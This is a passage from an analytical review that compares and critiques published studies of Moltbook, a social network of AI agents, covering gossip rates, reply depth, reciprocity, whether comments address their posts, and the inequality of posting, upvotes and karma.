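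The exponent cannot describe the whole vocabulary. If it held for all 92,297 words in the corpus, the most common word would make up 49 percent of the text, compared with 8 percent for an exponent of 1. The fit probably reflects mainly the rare words, which make up most of any vocabulary. Their frequencies also fall more steeply than 1/r in large collections of human text. Holtz took the human figure from earlier literature and did not run the same fit on Reddit. The corpus also includes every duplicate and long loops of one repeated phrase, so even a fair comparison would not separate differences in style from the effects of spam.

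The phrase "my human" is more distinctive of Moltbook and appears in about 9.4 percent of messages. Holtz describes it as a cultural norm that emerged on the platform. However, Moltbook's skill file already used "your human" in its suggestions for what to post, so agents did not need to learn the phrase from one another.

### Gossip and disagreement

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* compares what agents and people use language for, taking its human posts from PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. It defines gossip as evaluative talk about someone outside the conversation. It used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to apply this definition to 1,500 random posts from each forum.

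By this count, 35.4 percent of PTT posts and 2.5 percent of Moltbook posts are gossip. Much of the human gossip is about celebrities and politicians, and many Moltbook posts only mint tokens. Excluding gossip about human celebrities lowers the rates to 13.8 and 2.3 percent, and also excluding minting posts raises Moltbook's to 5.3 percent. The remaining gap depends on the PTT boards chosen. Gossip about people other than celebrities makes up 59.6 percent of posts on the relationship board but 1.4 percent on the basketball board, below Moltbook's rate. The paper cautions against comparing single boards this way, because gossip about a basketball board's public figures is excluded as celebrity gossip, while gossip about Moltbook's famous agents still counts.

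Agents also use different evidence than humans to support gossip. In talk about peers, 36.8 percent of Moltbook's episodes cite a quotation, log or other document, compared with 8.7 percent on PTT, where people more often report what they saw themselves. But 404 of PTT's 423 episodes come from the relationship board. This may explain part of the gap, since a partner's behaviour is rarely logged, while nearly everything one agent knows about another is text.

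The clearest difference is how often replies challenge the original judgment. At least one reply did so in 65.1 percent of PTT threads and 21.3 percent of Moltbook threads. Longer threads give more chances for a challenge. If each reply had an 8 percent chance of being one, 22 percent of threads with three replies would contain a challenge, compared with 66 percent of threads with 13 replies. The team reports that the gap remains after controlling for thread depth. The evidence for individual replies is much weaker, because human checks showed that the model often misclassified Moltbook comments. After correction, the estimates are that a PTT reply is between 1.0 and 2.4 times as likely as a Moltbook reply to be a challenge, and the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no difference.

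### What produces the signature

Some of the gaps between Moltbook and Reddit text also appear in other comparisons of models and people, but others reverse, so the signature does not seem to belong to language models in general. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), a study of a live game that middle-school pupils played alongside AI agents, the pupils used more function words than the agents, as Reddit users do. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), however, finds that donation appeals written by a model contain far more emotional language than appeals written by people, with effect sizes of 1.11 and 1.02 in its two studies. The complexity gap also reverses in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), which tests six models and finds that human text is more complex. Models evidently write with plenty of emotion when the task calls for it, so Moltbook's flat tone is not a fixed property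 of their text.

The lack of anger may come from the polite assistant character that companies train their models to adopt. GPT-5.2 was also less hostile than people when Chakraborty and colleagues had it continue Reddit threads, whether or not they gave it a human persona. Goyal and colleagues did not collect posts on the same subjects from an ordinary chatbot, so they cannot separate the effect of this character from the effect of the forum.

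The forum's instructions are a likely source of some of the agents' habits. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* examined the text that one representative agent receives before it writes, and found about 25,300 tokens that are there whatever post it is answering. A 200-token post would be less than 1 percent of the total. The fixed text includes a file that tells the agent "these files are your memory" and directions to welcome newcomers warmly and respond politely, which could help explain why agents talk about memory and rarely challenge each other. The paper concludes that such files largely determine what agents write, but it infers this from the files' content and position and did not test whether changing them changes the writing. A short post can also affect a reply more than thousands of tokens of tool descriptions.

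In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built personas from the names, profiles and up to five earlier posts of real Moltbook agents, then had five open models play them in a simulated forum. They rotated which model played which persona across runs. A classifier identified the model from the wording of a single post or comment 92 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time for personas it had not seen in training. It identified the persona 33 percent of the time.

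Those two figures are not directly comparable, because there were five models and 43 personas. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time for models and 2.3 percent for personas, so the personas clearly affected the text too. A fairer test is to average all the text from each combination of model and persona, then find the most similar other combination. In 92 percent of cases, the closest match was the same model with a different persona. GLM-4 favoured phrases such as "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures", while gpt-oss wrote about audit trails and cryptographic proofs.

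The model an agent ran on also affected how much attention the agent received. Agents running on gpt-oss got 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. In simulations with four models, the choice of model explained 31.7 percent of the variation in comments per post, while the persona explained 5.6 percent. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for the text, the model's identity explained almost nothing more, so the other agents were apparently responding to how the model wrote.

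Some of the differences between agents on Moltbook are therefore probably differences between models. The simulation does not show that operators have little influence, because it based each persona on only five posts of about 500 characters each. That is roughly 600 tokens, compared with about 3,430 in the configuration files of the agent examined in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* The simulation also used fairly small open models. It included no human writers, so it can distinguish one model's style from another's but cannot identify what they share.

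## Reply depth, reciprocity and whether comments answer the post

Agents on Moltbook seldom reply to one another's comments. Roughly one comment in 16 is a reply to another comment, compared with two in three in similar Reddit communities. Agents also reply back to each other less often than Reddit users do, though the gap is far smaller than in the most quoted figures. It is harder to tell whether comments respond to the content of the post, because the usual measures work poorly on short comments.

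### A small thread as an example

Suppose an agent called Ada publishes a post, and the thread under it looks like this:

- Ben comments on the post (depth 1)
  - Ada replies to Ben (depth 2)
    - Ben replies to Ada (depth 3)
- Cleo comments on the post (depth 1)
- Dan comments on the post (depth 1)

The mean comment depth is (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6, and the maximum thread depth is 3. Two of the five comments are nested (they reply to another comment), and three have no reply. In a flat thread, every comment replies directly to the post, so the maximum depth is 1.

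To measure reciprocity, researchers draw a link from each agent to every agent it has replied to, counting repeated replies only once. Ben, Cleo and Dan each have a link to Ada, and Ada has one to Ben. Two of the four links are returned, so reciprocity is 50 percent. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) counts pairs of agents instead of links. One of the three pairs in the same thread is mutual, so reciprocity is 33 percent. A crawler that missed the two nested comments would record a flat thread with a reciprocity of 0.

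Whether a comment responds to another depends on its content. The thread has the same shape whether Dan answered Ada's argument or advertised a cryptocurrency.

### How many comments answer other comments

Holtz finds that comments in Moltbook's first three and a half days had a mean depth of 1.07 and a maximum of 5, and that 93.5 percent had no reply. Later studies cover far more text and find similar patterns. Zhu, Tyson and Hui collected 139,981 nested replies and 2.41 million direct comments for *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook* (2026). *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) covers five Moltbook communities and a Reddit counterpart for each.

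| Source | Text examined | Nested share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Jan 27 – Jan 31 | about 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Jan 27 – Feb 10 | 5.5% |
| Shekkizhar and Earle | Jan 27 – Feb 17 | 5.0% |
| Ayan | Jan 27 – Mar 29 | 6.6% |
| *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* | Five Moltbook communities | 6.4% |
| *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* | Five Reddit communities | 66.3% |

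In every pair, the Moltbook community has a smaller share of nested comments (4.4 to 7.8 percent) than the Reddit one (48.1 to 75.8 percent). Ayan also gives a mean depth of 1.03, which cannot be right if 6.6 percent of comments are nested, because the mean would then be at least 1.066.

Shekkizhar and Earle found the same nested share in three public datasets and conclude that it reflects the forum rather than the crawlers. This inference is weakened by the crawlers' use of the same API, since they could all have missed the same replies. But to account for the gap with Reddit, they would have had to miss about 97 percent of nested replies. They found about six for every 94 direct comments, while a Reddit-like share would require about 183.

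Floods of comments on a few posts also lower the share of nested replies. In Ayan's data, 0.16 percent of posts hold 52.8 percent of the comments, mostly short, formulaic ones from a few accounts. Even if every comment on those posts replied directly to the post, only 14 percent of comments on the remaining posts would be nested.

### Why one study finds 86 percent of threads flat and another 13

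Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6 percent of 519,297 threads with comments are flat and only 0.5 percent reach depth 3. De Marzo and colleagues, who count only threads with at least 25 comments, report that 13.2 percent are flat and that the median maximum depth is 3. This restriction explains most of the disagreement.

A thread with one comment is always flat, and the median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data has only two commenters. If each comment after the first has a 7 percent chance of being nested, a thread with n comments is flat with probability 0.93ⁿ⁻¹. That is about 86 percent for three comments, 17 percent for 25 and 3 percent for 50. The same rate of nesting can therefore produce both published figures.

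This simple model underestimates how deep threads go. If nested replies landed on earlier comments at random, fewer than four in ten threads would reach depth 3 even at 99 comments, but the actual median is 3. Either nested replies form chains, like the exchange between Ada and Ben, or the more complete trees of De Marzo and colleagues contain a larger share of nested replies.

Threads with more comments are wider but hardly any deeper. Maximum depth grows roughly as n^0.1, where n is the number of comments, and width, the largest number of comments at any one depth, grows roughly as n^1.1. When a thread grows from 25 to 75 comments, its width more than triples but its depth increases by about 12 percent. Most of these threads contain some nesting, but very few go beyond depth 7.

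Three other differences between the studies matter less, or at least nobody has measured how much they matter:

- The crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues lacks some nested replies, so their share of flat threads is too high.
- De Marzo and colleagues leave out flooded threads, which are probably mostly flat, and threads with 100 or more comments. The deepest thread that Zerhoudi and colleagues found has 47 levels, and a chain like that could easily fall to either rule.
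- The longer study includes seven months after the heartbeat redesign, and its later threads may differ from the early ones.

### Reciprocity depends on which replies count

Published figures for reciprocity on Moltbook run from 2.7 to 19.7 percent. The number of mutual pairs helps to explain why.

| Source | Period | Links | Mutual pairs | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Jan 27 – Jan 31, 2026 | 70,145 | 6,899 | 19.7% |
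| Zhu and colleagues | Jan 27 – Feb 10, 2026 | 697,688 | about 47,400 | 13.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27 – Mar 9, 2026 | 1,151,825 | 18,855 | 3.3% |
| Ayan | Jan 27 – Mar 29, 2026 | 1.19 million | about 16,000 | 2.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Reddit | Dec 25 – Dec 31, 2025 | 51.9 million | about 8 million | 31.0% |

All of these figures use the same formula, the share of directed links that are returned. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that only 18,855 of 1,151,825 directed pairs are reciprocal. Each reciprocal pair contains two links, so 37,710 links are returned, which is 3.3 percent and not the 1.6 percent that comes from dividing the two reported numbers. Holtz has 70,145 directed links, or 63,246 if direction is ignored. The difference is the 6,899 mutual pairs, which contain 13,798 links, or 19.7 percent of the directed total.

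Once two agents have replied to each other, they remain a mutual pair however long data collection continues. Zerhoudi and colleagues' network, which covers data up to March 9, should therefore contain at least as many mutual pairs as Zhu and colleagues' network, which stops at February 10. It has fewer than half as many, so it must be missing many reciprocal replies.

Ayan draws links only from commenters to the author of the post, so if Ada answers Ben's comment under her own post, her reply does not count. They become a mutual pair only if she also comments on one of his posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues have almost as many links as Ayan and similar reciprocity, so they probably either used the same rule or lost the nested replies in the crawl. Leaving out nested replies can greatly reduce the number of mutual pairs. Holtz's data contain about 8,000 nested replies, enough to account for all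 6,899 mutual pairs.

A real decline in reciprocity may also explain part of the difference. Holtz and Zhu and colleagues both count replies to comments, and reciprocity falls from 19.7 percent in Holtz to 13.6 percent in Zhu and colleagues. By February 10, more than half of the agents in the network had never commented, so they could not return a reply. A few accounts commented very widely. The usual formula for network centralisation implies that the busiest had replied to roughly 44 percent of all the other agents. However, Ayan's weekly figures stay near 2.7 percent throughout, so time alone cannot explain the gap between them and Holtz's 19.7 percent.

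Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3 percent reply reciprocity with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. The 22 percent is the share of Twitter follower relationships that are mutual. The 3.3 and 22 percent figures measure different behaviour, because following someone back takes one click and lasts until undone, whereas returning a reply requires a new message.

Zhu and colleagues make a much better comparison because they apply one definition to both sites. They find reciprocity of 13.6 percent on Moltbook, a little under half of Reddit's 31.0 percent. The true gap may be wider, because agents had more chances to meet again: the Moltbook data cover 39,557 agents over 15 days, while the Reddit data cover 7.9 million users over one week. But the team also removed Reddit accounts with bot-like names and kept Moltbook's flooding accounts, which may have exaggerated the gap. They describe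 the 13.6 percent as the share of comments that lead to a reply, but it is a share of links between agents.

### Patterns among three or more agents

Di Ciocco and colleagues sorted every group of three users connected by comments into 13 patterns. In one pattern, a user comments on two others who neither reply nor interact with each other. This pattern makes up a larger share of the groups on Moltbook than on early Reddit. Most of the other patterns are more common on early Reddit, including chains (A comments on B, who comments on C) and those in which two users comment on each other.

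The team interprets this as broadcasting, and the finding is consistent with the low reciprocity. But a few accounts can dominate the count. An agent that comments on 10,000 others who have no links among themselves creates about 50 million copies of the first pattern, while an agent that comments on ten creates 45. The shares must also add up to 100 percent, so a surplus of one pattern lowers the shares of the rest. The result describes the forum's busiest commenters much better than a typical agent.

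*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) treats a post's author and everyone who comments on the post within the same hour as one group. On Moltbook, 96.9 percent of groups have three or more members, compared with 44.7 percent on Reddit. But Moltbook scores lower on equality within groups, at 0.413, compared with 0.524 for Reddit and 0.691 for people at a conference who wore proximity sensors.

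The score equals 1 minus a Gini coefficient of the members' activity, measured as the number of groups each member has joined anywhere on the site, so it does not show who replied to whom. Three agents that have each joined five groups score 1, even if none of them ever answers another. If they have joined 1, 1 and 10 groups, they score 0.25, even if they are having a long conversation. A low score shows that very active and barely active agents meet in the same threads.

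Lu and colleagues introduce the problem by stating that 93.5 percent of posts receive no replies. This is almost certainly Holtz's figure for comments, since nearly all posts in Holtz's data received a reply. Lu and colleagues' weekly results show the share of groups with three or more members dropping from 79 to 37 percent in the seventh week, so the 96.9 percent figure describes the later forum poorly. In a separate experiment, they placed 22 language models in small simulated forums and found that the equality score barely depended on the model, which is unsurprising because the experimenters decided which agents shared a group.

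### Fast first comments

The median wait for a post's first comment was under a minute in three of the four datasets where it was reported. Zhu and colleagues find a wait of 47 seconds on Moltbook and nearly 11 minutes on Reddit, though they time the first link between two accounts rather than the first comment. The median Moltbook post gains half of its links within three minutes and its last after about two hours, compared with nearly two hours and nearly seven hours on Reddit.

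Zerhoudi and colleagues find that 52.3 percent of first comments arrive within a minute and a tenth within six seconds, while 7.5 percent take more than a day. They conclude that automated responders write the fast comments without reading the post. Speed alone is weak evidence for this, because a language model can read a post and write a short answer in a few seconds. Agents also don't have to watch the feed constantly for a post to get a quick comment. If 10,000 agents each visit once every four hours at scattered times, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average.

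The visits seem scattered. Eziz looked for a four-hour rhythm in the first week's comments, using a measure that is 0 when activity is spread evenly over the cycle and 1 when it all falls at the same moment. The result was 0.03.

Ayan reports a much longer median wait for the first comment, 18.5 minutes, with only 6.8 percent of first comments arriving within a minute. The later end date of Ayan's data does not explain the difference, because the median in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data was still 68 seconds in early March. The other three figures agree closely and are safer to use.

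Replies to comments are also quick when they come at all. Eziz treats the share of comments answered within a given time as the share that ever get an answer multiplied by the share of those answers that arrive in time. On Moltbook, the first of these shares is the small one. If 6.5 percent of comments get an answer and nine in ten of those answers come within an hour, then 5.9 percent of comments are answered within an hour. Faster replies could raise this only to 6.5 percent. Eziz notes that this pattern would appear if agents seldom returned to threads, but that the way the forum ranks posts or limits commenting could also produce it.

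### How often authors return to their threads

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the poster wrote none of the comments in 474,644 of 519,297 threads with comments, or 91.4 percent. Their abstract misstates this as the share of post authors who never return to their own threads. An agent that started 100 of these threads and commented in ten of them would add 90 to the count, even though it did return.

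The missing nested replies probably make this share too high. Token posts have a smaller effect. By Ayan's figures, they make up about 18 percent of the posts that receive comments, and a minting script doesn't need to return to the thread. If no token poster returned, excluding these posts would raise the share of threads with the poster present from 8.6 to about 10.5 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the human figure on Reddit at 30 to 40 percent, so a large gap would remain.

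They also call 39.5 percent of threads "hijacked" because one agent other than the author writes more than half of the comments. Any thread whose only comment comes from another agent meets that definition, so their count of monologues is more informative. Another agent wrote at least five comments in 58,747 threads (11 percent), while the author did so in only 4,954.

Agents sometimes return to other agents' threads. Shekkizhar and Earle paired each agent with every post it commented on, and in about a fifth of these pairs the agent commented more than once. One agent left 1,002 comments on a single post, however, so repeated comments are not necessarily conversation.

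### Support, disagreement and no relation

Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on public debates and social media discussions to test whether comments engage with an argument. It labels the relation between two messages as support, conflict, rephrasing or none. On Moltbook, it found no relation in 64.6 percent of pairs, support in 34.2 percent, rephrasing in 1.3 percent and conflict in 0.01 percent.

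The team goes too far in interpreting "no relation" as no connection in content, because a question or joke about the post, or a word of thanks, can be on topic without supporting or attacking a claim. For replies to posts, the team also analyzed only the first comment, which is the most likely to come from an automatic responder. Without the same test on Reddit threads, we can't tell how unusual 64.6 percent is.

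The conflict figure is implausibly low. The team describes about 639,000 pairs, and 0.01 percent of those would be roughly 64. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* found challenges in about a fifth of Moltbook's gossip threads alone, and errors by that paper's model are very unlikely to explain so large a difference. More likely, the classifier behind the conflict figure misses disagreement that agents express politely.

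Disagreement seems to have few consequences. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* finds that repairs and public corrections are close to absent on Moltbook after one agent challenges another. Flat threads contribute to this, because a correction normally needs at least one more reply.

### Shared words and shared meaning

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measure how many words direct comments share with their posts, but they report the average Jaccard similarity as 0.69 percent in one passage and 3.2 percent in another. They describe both figures in the same way and do not explain the difference, so neither is reliable.

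Even a correct value would be hard to interpret, because Jaccard similarity is always low when a short text is compared with a much longer one. If a comment with 20 different words shares four of them with a post that has 100, the similarity is 4/116, or 3.4 percent, although a fifth of the comment's words appear in the post. If it shares four words with another 20-word comment, the similarity is 4/36, or 11 percent. This effect of length probably explains much of the difference that Shekkizhar and Earle report between direct comments (0.024) and nested replies (0.095), because they compare nested replies with the parent comment instead of the post.

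Shekkizhar and Earle removed common words such as "the" from about 50,000 comments and posts, then measured how much more similar each comment was to its own post than to ten random posts on average. By this measure, 65 percent of comments share no distinguishing vocabulary with their post. Longer comments score higher, but most comments are short.

The pair repeated the test with embeddings to catch paraphrases. In the sample, 56 percent of comments shared no content words with their post, but 29 percent of those were still clearly closer in meaning to it than to random posts. About 40 percent of all comments therefore showed no connection to their post by either method.

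Ayan reaches a more favourable conclusion from a similar test on ordinary posts. The average cosine similarity is 0.182 between a comment and its own post and 0.117 between a comment and a random one. Ayan takes this as proof that agents read the posts they comment on, but an average cannot show that all of them do. If relevant comments had a similarity of 0.4 and the rest had the random average of 0.117, the overall average would be 0.182 with only 23 percent of comments relevant. The random posts also come from the whole forum, so a generic remark about markets under a post in m/trading would score above the random average even if its author had read only the name of the submolt.

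Zerhoudi and colleagues' own topic labels agree with Ayan's result, although the team concludes that comments have no topical connection to posts. The labels use nine categories, and for the average author, 53.1 percent of comments fall into the same category as the post. Given the overall mix of topics, about 18 percent would match by chance. The connection is clearly better than random, although the labelled subset contains little spam and a shared category is a loose standard.

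Shekkizhar and Earle also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify 2,000 comments. It classified 28 percent as spam, 22 percent as off topic, 17 percent as self-promotion, and only 25 percent as on topic or substantive. These shares don't represent comments overall, because the researchers deliberately drew three-quarters of the sample from comments that shared no distinguishing words with their post. Adjusting for that would lower the spam share to roughly 25 percent. The boundaries between categories are also uncertain, since a second Claude model chose the same category for only 66.5 percent of the comments in a smaller sample.

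Lastly, Shekkizhar and Earle measure how much each comment adds to the ones before it. By the 15th comment on a post, only 32 percent of the words are new to the thread, and by the 30th, under 10 percent. They infer that later commenters mostly repeat earlier ones. Some of the decline would occur in any discussion, because common words appear early and people discussing the same subject use the same terms. Threads long enough to have a 30th comment are also the most likely to contain floods of identical text. Comparing these results with Reddit threads, after removing duplicates from both, would show how much of the repetition is peculiar to agents.

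## Concentration of posting, upvotes and karma

A few agents write much of Moltbook's text, a small share of posts gets most of the upvotes, and a handful of accounts hold more karma than their surviving posts could have earned. Each of these separate inequalities has its own Gini coefficient. The most extreme figures are for upvotes in Moltbook's first days, when a flaw let programs vote repeatedly.

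### Who writes

Posting is much less concentrated than commenting, so a coefficient for "activity" depends on how the two are combined.

| Source | Dates in 2026 | What is counted | Gini | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Jan 27 – Jan 31 | Posts and comments | 0.839 | – |
| Goyal and colleagues, five Moltbook communities | Jan 27 – Feb 9 | Posts and comments | 0.84 | 47.7% |
| Goyal and colleagues, five Reddit communities | Jan 27 – Feb 9 | Posts and comments | 0.47 | 13.5% |
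| Price and colleagues | Jan 28 – Feb 8 | Posts | 0.601 | – |
| Price and colleagues | Jan 28 – Feb 8 | Comments | 0.926 | – |
| Ayan | Jan 27 – Mar 29 | Posts | 0.746 | 31.7% |

Price and colleagues' two figures appear to include accounts that never posted or never commented. If a share z of accounts has nothing and the coefficient among the rest is G′, the overall coefficient is

G = z + (1 − z)G′.

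About 32 percent of their accounts never posted and 41 percent never commented. Excluding these inactive accounts gives coefficients of about 0.41 among agents that posted and 0.87 among agents that commented. The posting coefficient is probably too low because their crawl missed most posts. In Ayan's much fuller data, 28.7 percent of posting agents posted once and the median agent posted three times. The busiest agent published 10,235 posts, an average of one every eight minutes for two months.

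The gap between Moltbook's 0.84 and Reddit's 0.47 is partly due to Moltbook authors writing more texts each. Every author in Goyal and colleagues' sample wrote at least one text, so with an average of m texts per author, the coefficient cannot exceed 1 − 1/m. The average is 2.3 on Reddit and 14.8 on Moltbook, so the maximums are about 0.57 and 0.93. Reddit's 0.47 is therefore fairly close to its maximum.

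The top 1 percent's share is a better comparison because on Reddit it could have been more than half but was only 13.5 percent. On Moltbook, about 50 agents wrote nearly half of the text. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, compared with 216 for the busiest Reddit user.

### Which posts get the upvotes

*Toward AI Agent Behavior Research* (Wang, Luo and Bai, 2026) found that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, based on 70,033 posts with 1.71 million upvotes from the first days after launch. This is the most quoted figure about votes, and Li and colleagues repeat it in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) finds much less inequality among 28,683 posts.

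| What is counted | Source | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes per post | Wang and colleagues | 0.982 |
| Upvotes per post | *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | 0.68 |
| Upvotes per post | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 0.776 or 0.779 |
| Upvotes per agent | Price and colleagues | 0.992 |
| Upvotes per agent | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 0.901 or 0.931 |
| Karma per agent | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 0.935 or 0.966 |

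Zerhoudi and colleagues report two values for each quantity and do not explain the difference. This discrepancy affects their conclusion that inequality grows from posts to agents to karma. One pair of values shows a clear increase from upvotes per agent (0.901) to karma (0.966), but the other shows almost none (0.931 to 0.935).

Inflated scores probably explain much of the gap between the early and later figures. Price and colleagues recorded 886,840 upvotes on a single post. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' later crawl, the most upvoted post has 7,858, and all 1.3 million posts together have 3.16 million. Moltbook must have corrected or deleted the largest scores in between.

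Price and colleagues recalculated the Gini coefficient (G) without the 16 accounts that had the most upvotes, and it fell from 0.992 to 0.837. Removing a tiny group of accounts that holds a share s of all upvotes multiplies 1 − G by about 1/(1 − s). Because 1 − G rose about twentyfold, from 0.008 to 0.163, the 16 accounts must have held roughly 95 percent of all upvotes.

The 96.64 percent figure does not hold for the later data either, because a coefficient of 0.779 means the top tenth of posts had at most 88 percent of the upvotes. Votes were still very unequal, partly because 53.9 percent of posts had none, which alone would make the coefficient at least 0.539, even if all the other posts had equal scores.

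### Downvotes and votes on comments

Agents almost never downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 19,340 downvotes on posts, equal to 0.6 percent of the number of upvotes. In De Marzo and colleagues' data up to October, downvotes are 0.31 percent of 13.5 million votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues say downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 percent of votes on Reddit. A post's score on Moltbook is therefore practically its number of upvotes, and readers can't tell from a low score whether a post was bad or nobody noticed it.

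Comments get hardly any votes. The 6.7 million comments have only 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3 percent of them have no upvotes. Flooding explains little of this. Even if half of the comments were flooding and had no upvotes, 94.6 percent of the rest would still have none. In contrast, 86 percent of posts with a comment also have an upvote.

### Who holds the karma

The median agent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data has 1 karma, and the mean is 29. The agent with the most karma has about 235,000 but only four posts. The top five agents have 551,000 karma and 50 posts between them. Even if each of those posts had matched the highest score in the crawl, together they would have earned about 393,000 upvotes, less than the five agents' combined karma.

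Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that these accounts received their karma from outside rather than earning it by taking part. They have no direct evidence of this, and the early vote inflation is at least as good an explanation. If Moltbook corrected the scores of inflated posts but not their posters' karma, some accounts would have few posts and enormous karma. The AI Times' *Moltbook Security Vulnerabilities Exposed* also reports flaws that let bots inflate karma directly. Checking whether the five accounts wrote the posts with inflated scores in January and February would help settle the question.

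The coefficient is so high because at least half of the agents have almost no karma. The five accounts hold about 18 percent of all karma, but without them the coefficient would still be between 0.92 and 0.96.

A few accounts with huge karma and little activity may explain why karma seems unrelated to activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.050 between karma and an agent's number of posts and comments, and such outliers can pull a correlation towards zero. De Marzo and colleagues use rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme values, and find a correlation of 0.48 between an author's karma and the upvotes on a post. Authors with more karma do tend to get more upvotes, which is expected because votes contribute to karma.

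### Why upvotes grow more slowly than comments

De Marzo and colleagues found that the average number of upvotes on a post grows roughly as n^0.79, where n is its number of comments. Posts with ten times as many comments therefore average about 6.2 times as many upvotes, and posts with a hundred times as many comments average about 38 times as many. An earlier study of Reddit found an exponent of about 1, meaning that upvotes grew roughly in proportion to comments.

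A general reluctance to vote cannot explain why the exponent differs from 1. If agents upvoted half as readily as people, every post would have half the upvotes and the exponent would still be 1. The cause must be something that changes with the size of the discussion, and the team tested four possible causes.

The data do not support the first possibility, that upvotes alone misrepresent approval because large discussions attract more downvotes. Downvotes make up a slightly smaller share of votes in large discussions than in small ones, and they are so rare that subtracting them changes the exponent only from 0.788 to 0.787.

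The second explanation was that agents vote for well-known authors, while comments follow the discussion. An author's karma, followers and similar measures do predict upvotes. By themselves they explain 25 percent of the variation, compared with 16 percent for discussion size. But adding them to the model barely changes the coefficient for discussion size, from 0.422 to 0.418. The team also split authors into three equal groups by karma. The exponent was 0.906 in the lowest group and 0.671 in the highest, so upvotes lag most for authors with high karma. This split is hard to interpret because upvotes raise karma, so it partly sorts posts by the outcome it is supposed to explain. Splitting by followers gave nearly the same pattern.

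Third, votes might stop early while comments keep arriving. The team followed 757,146 posts for three days. After 24 hours, the average post had 99.4 percent of its final upvotes and 98.3 percent of its final comments, and the exponent stayed near 0.67 at every post age. This rules out a slow drift over several days, but is less conclusive about the first hours, when most comments arrive, because the crawler recorded each post only once a day.

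The last explanation considered was that arguments might attract replies but not approval. The team counted comments containing words of agreement or disagreement. Both became more common in larger discussions, and agreement grew faster. The exponent was 0.788 where disagreement was more common and 0.754 where agreement was, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Word lists are a crude measure of argument, and 63.8 percent of the posts had no disagreement word in their comments, but none of the results support this explanation.

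The team leaves the cause open and did not test one possibility, repeated commenting. An agent can comment on a post many times but has only one vote. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*, researchers found posts that stayed at the top of the forum's "hot" feed for more than 17 days, so agents commented on them repeatedly. A new vote also cancelled the earlier one, so an agent that forgot its first upvote could remove it by voting again. Repeated commenting could produce the exponent of 0.79 if comments per commenter rose by about 60 percent for every tenfold increase in comments. People on Reddit also comment repeatedly, so the effect would have to be stronger on Moltbook. Fitting upvotes against the number of different commenters would test this.

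### Whether votes reflect quality

None of these studies compared votes with human ratings of post quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead correlate upvotes with features that might indicate quality. The correlation is 0.063 for word count, 0.018 for containing a link, and 0.317 for the number of comments. They conclude that votes carry no signal about quality and that the correlation with comments comes from visibility, because upvoted posts rise in the feed and then attract comments and more votes.

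*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* finds that longer posts get more upvotes on average. Posts under 500 characters average 3.0 upvotes, those of 500 to 2,000 average 10.6, and longer ones average 15.8. But scores vary so much within each group that the three length groups account for only about 7 percent of the variation in upvotes, so length is a poor guide to how any single post will score. Minting posts are short and rarely attract attention, so the pattern may come from agents skipping them. That would help filter out spam, but it would not help a reader choose between two ordinary posts.

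Visibility very likely affects upvotes. Price and colleagues sorted agents into four equal groups by the date of their first post, and median upvotes fell from 21 in the earliest group to 1 in the latest. The mean fell from 1,692 to 1.9, but the inflated accounts distort it. Early agents also had more time to collect votes and less competition, and their operators may have been more skilled, as the team points out. Visibility affects votes on human sites too. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely.

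The agents' instructions may also explain the shortage of votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the heartbeat file told agents to comment but did not list voting as a step. However, voting hardly changed in the four days after a redesigned file told agents to upvote what they enjoyed. Even if the missing step explains why agents vote so little, it would not explain which posts they vote for.

Some votes are cast without reading the comment, as with a tool that a security researcher built for Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* (2026), which could upvote random comments. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, by Li and colleagues, interprets upvotes as acknowledgement of valid information rather than emotional support, but the two cannot be distinguished from vote counts alone.

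Votes may affect how much agents post, even if they are a poor measure of quality. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, finds that agents post more after one of their posts gets many upvotes. If that is right, inflated scores could have led some agents to write more.

### Comparison with human platforms

Wang, Luo and Bai compare their Gini coefficient of 0.982 with values of 0.20 to 0.60, which they call common in human social and economic systems. Attention on human social media is far more unequal than that range suggests. In *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016), the top 20 percent of sampled Twitter users had 97 percent of the followers and 93 percent of the retweets. The retweet share implies a coefficient of at least 0.73, close to the 0.78 for upvotes on Moltbook posts once the inflated scores were gone.

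Comments are less concentrated in a few posts on Moltbook than they are on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues fit a power law with an exponent of 2.22 to Moltbook's larger discussions, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit. An exponent of 2.22 implies that about 6 percent of posts with more than 100 comments have more than 1,000, compared with 13 to 20 percent at Reddit's exponents. The Moltbook figure excludes flooded threads, which would add many very large discussions.

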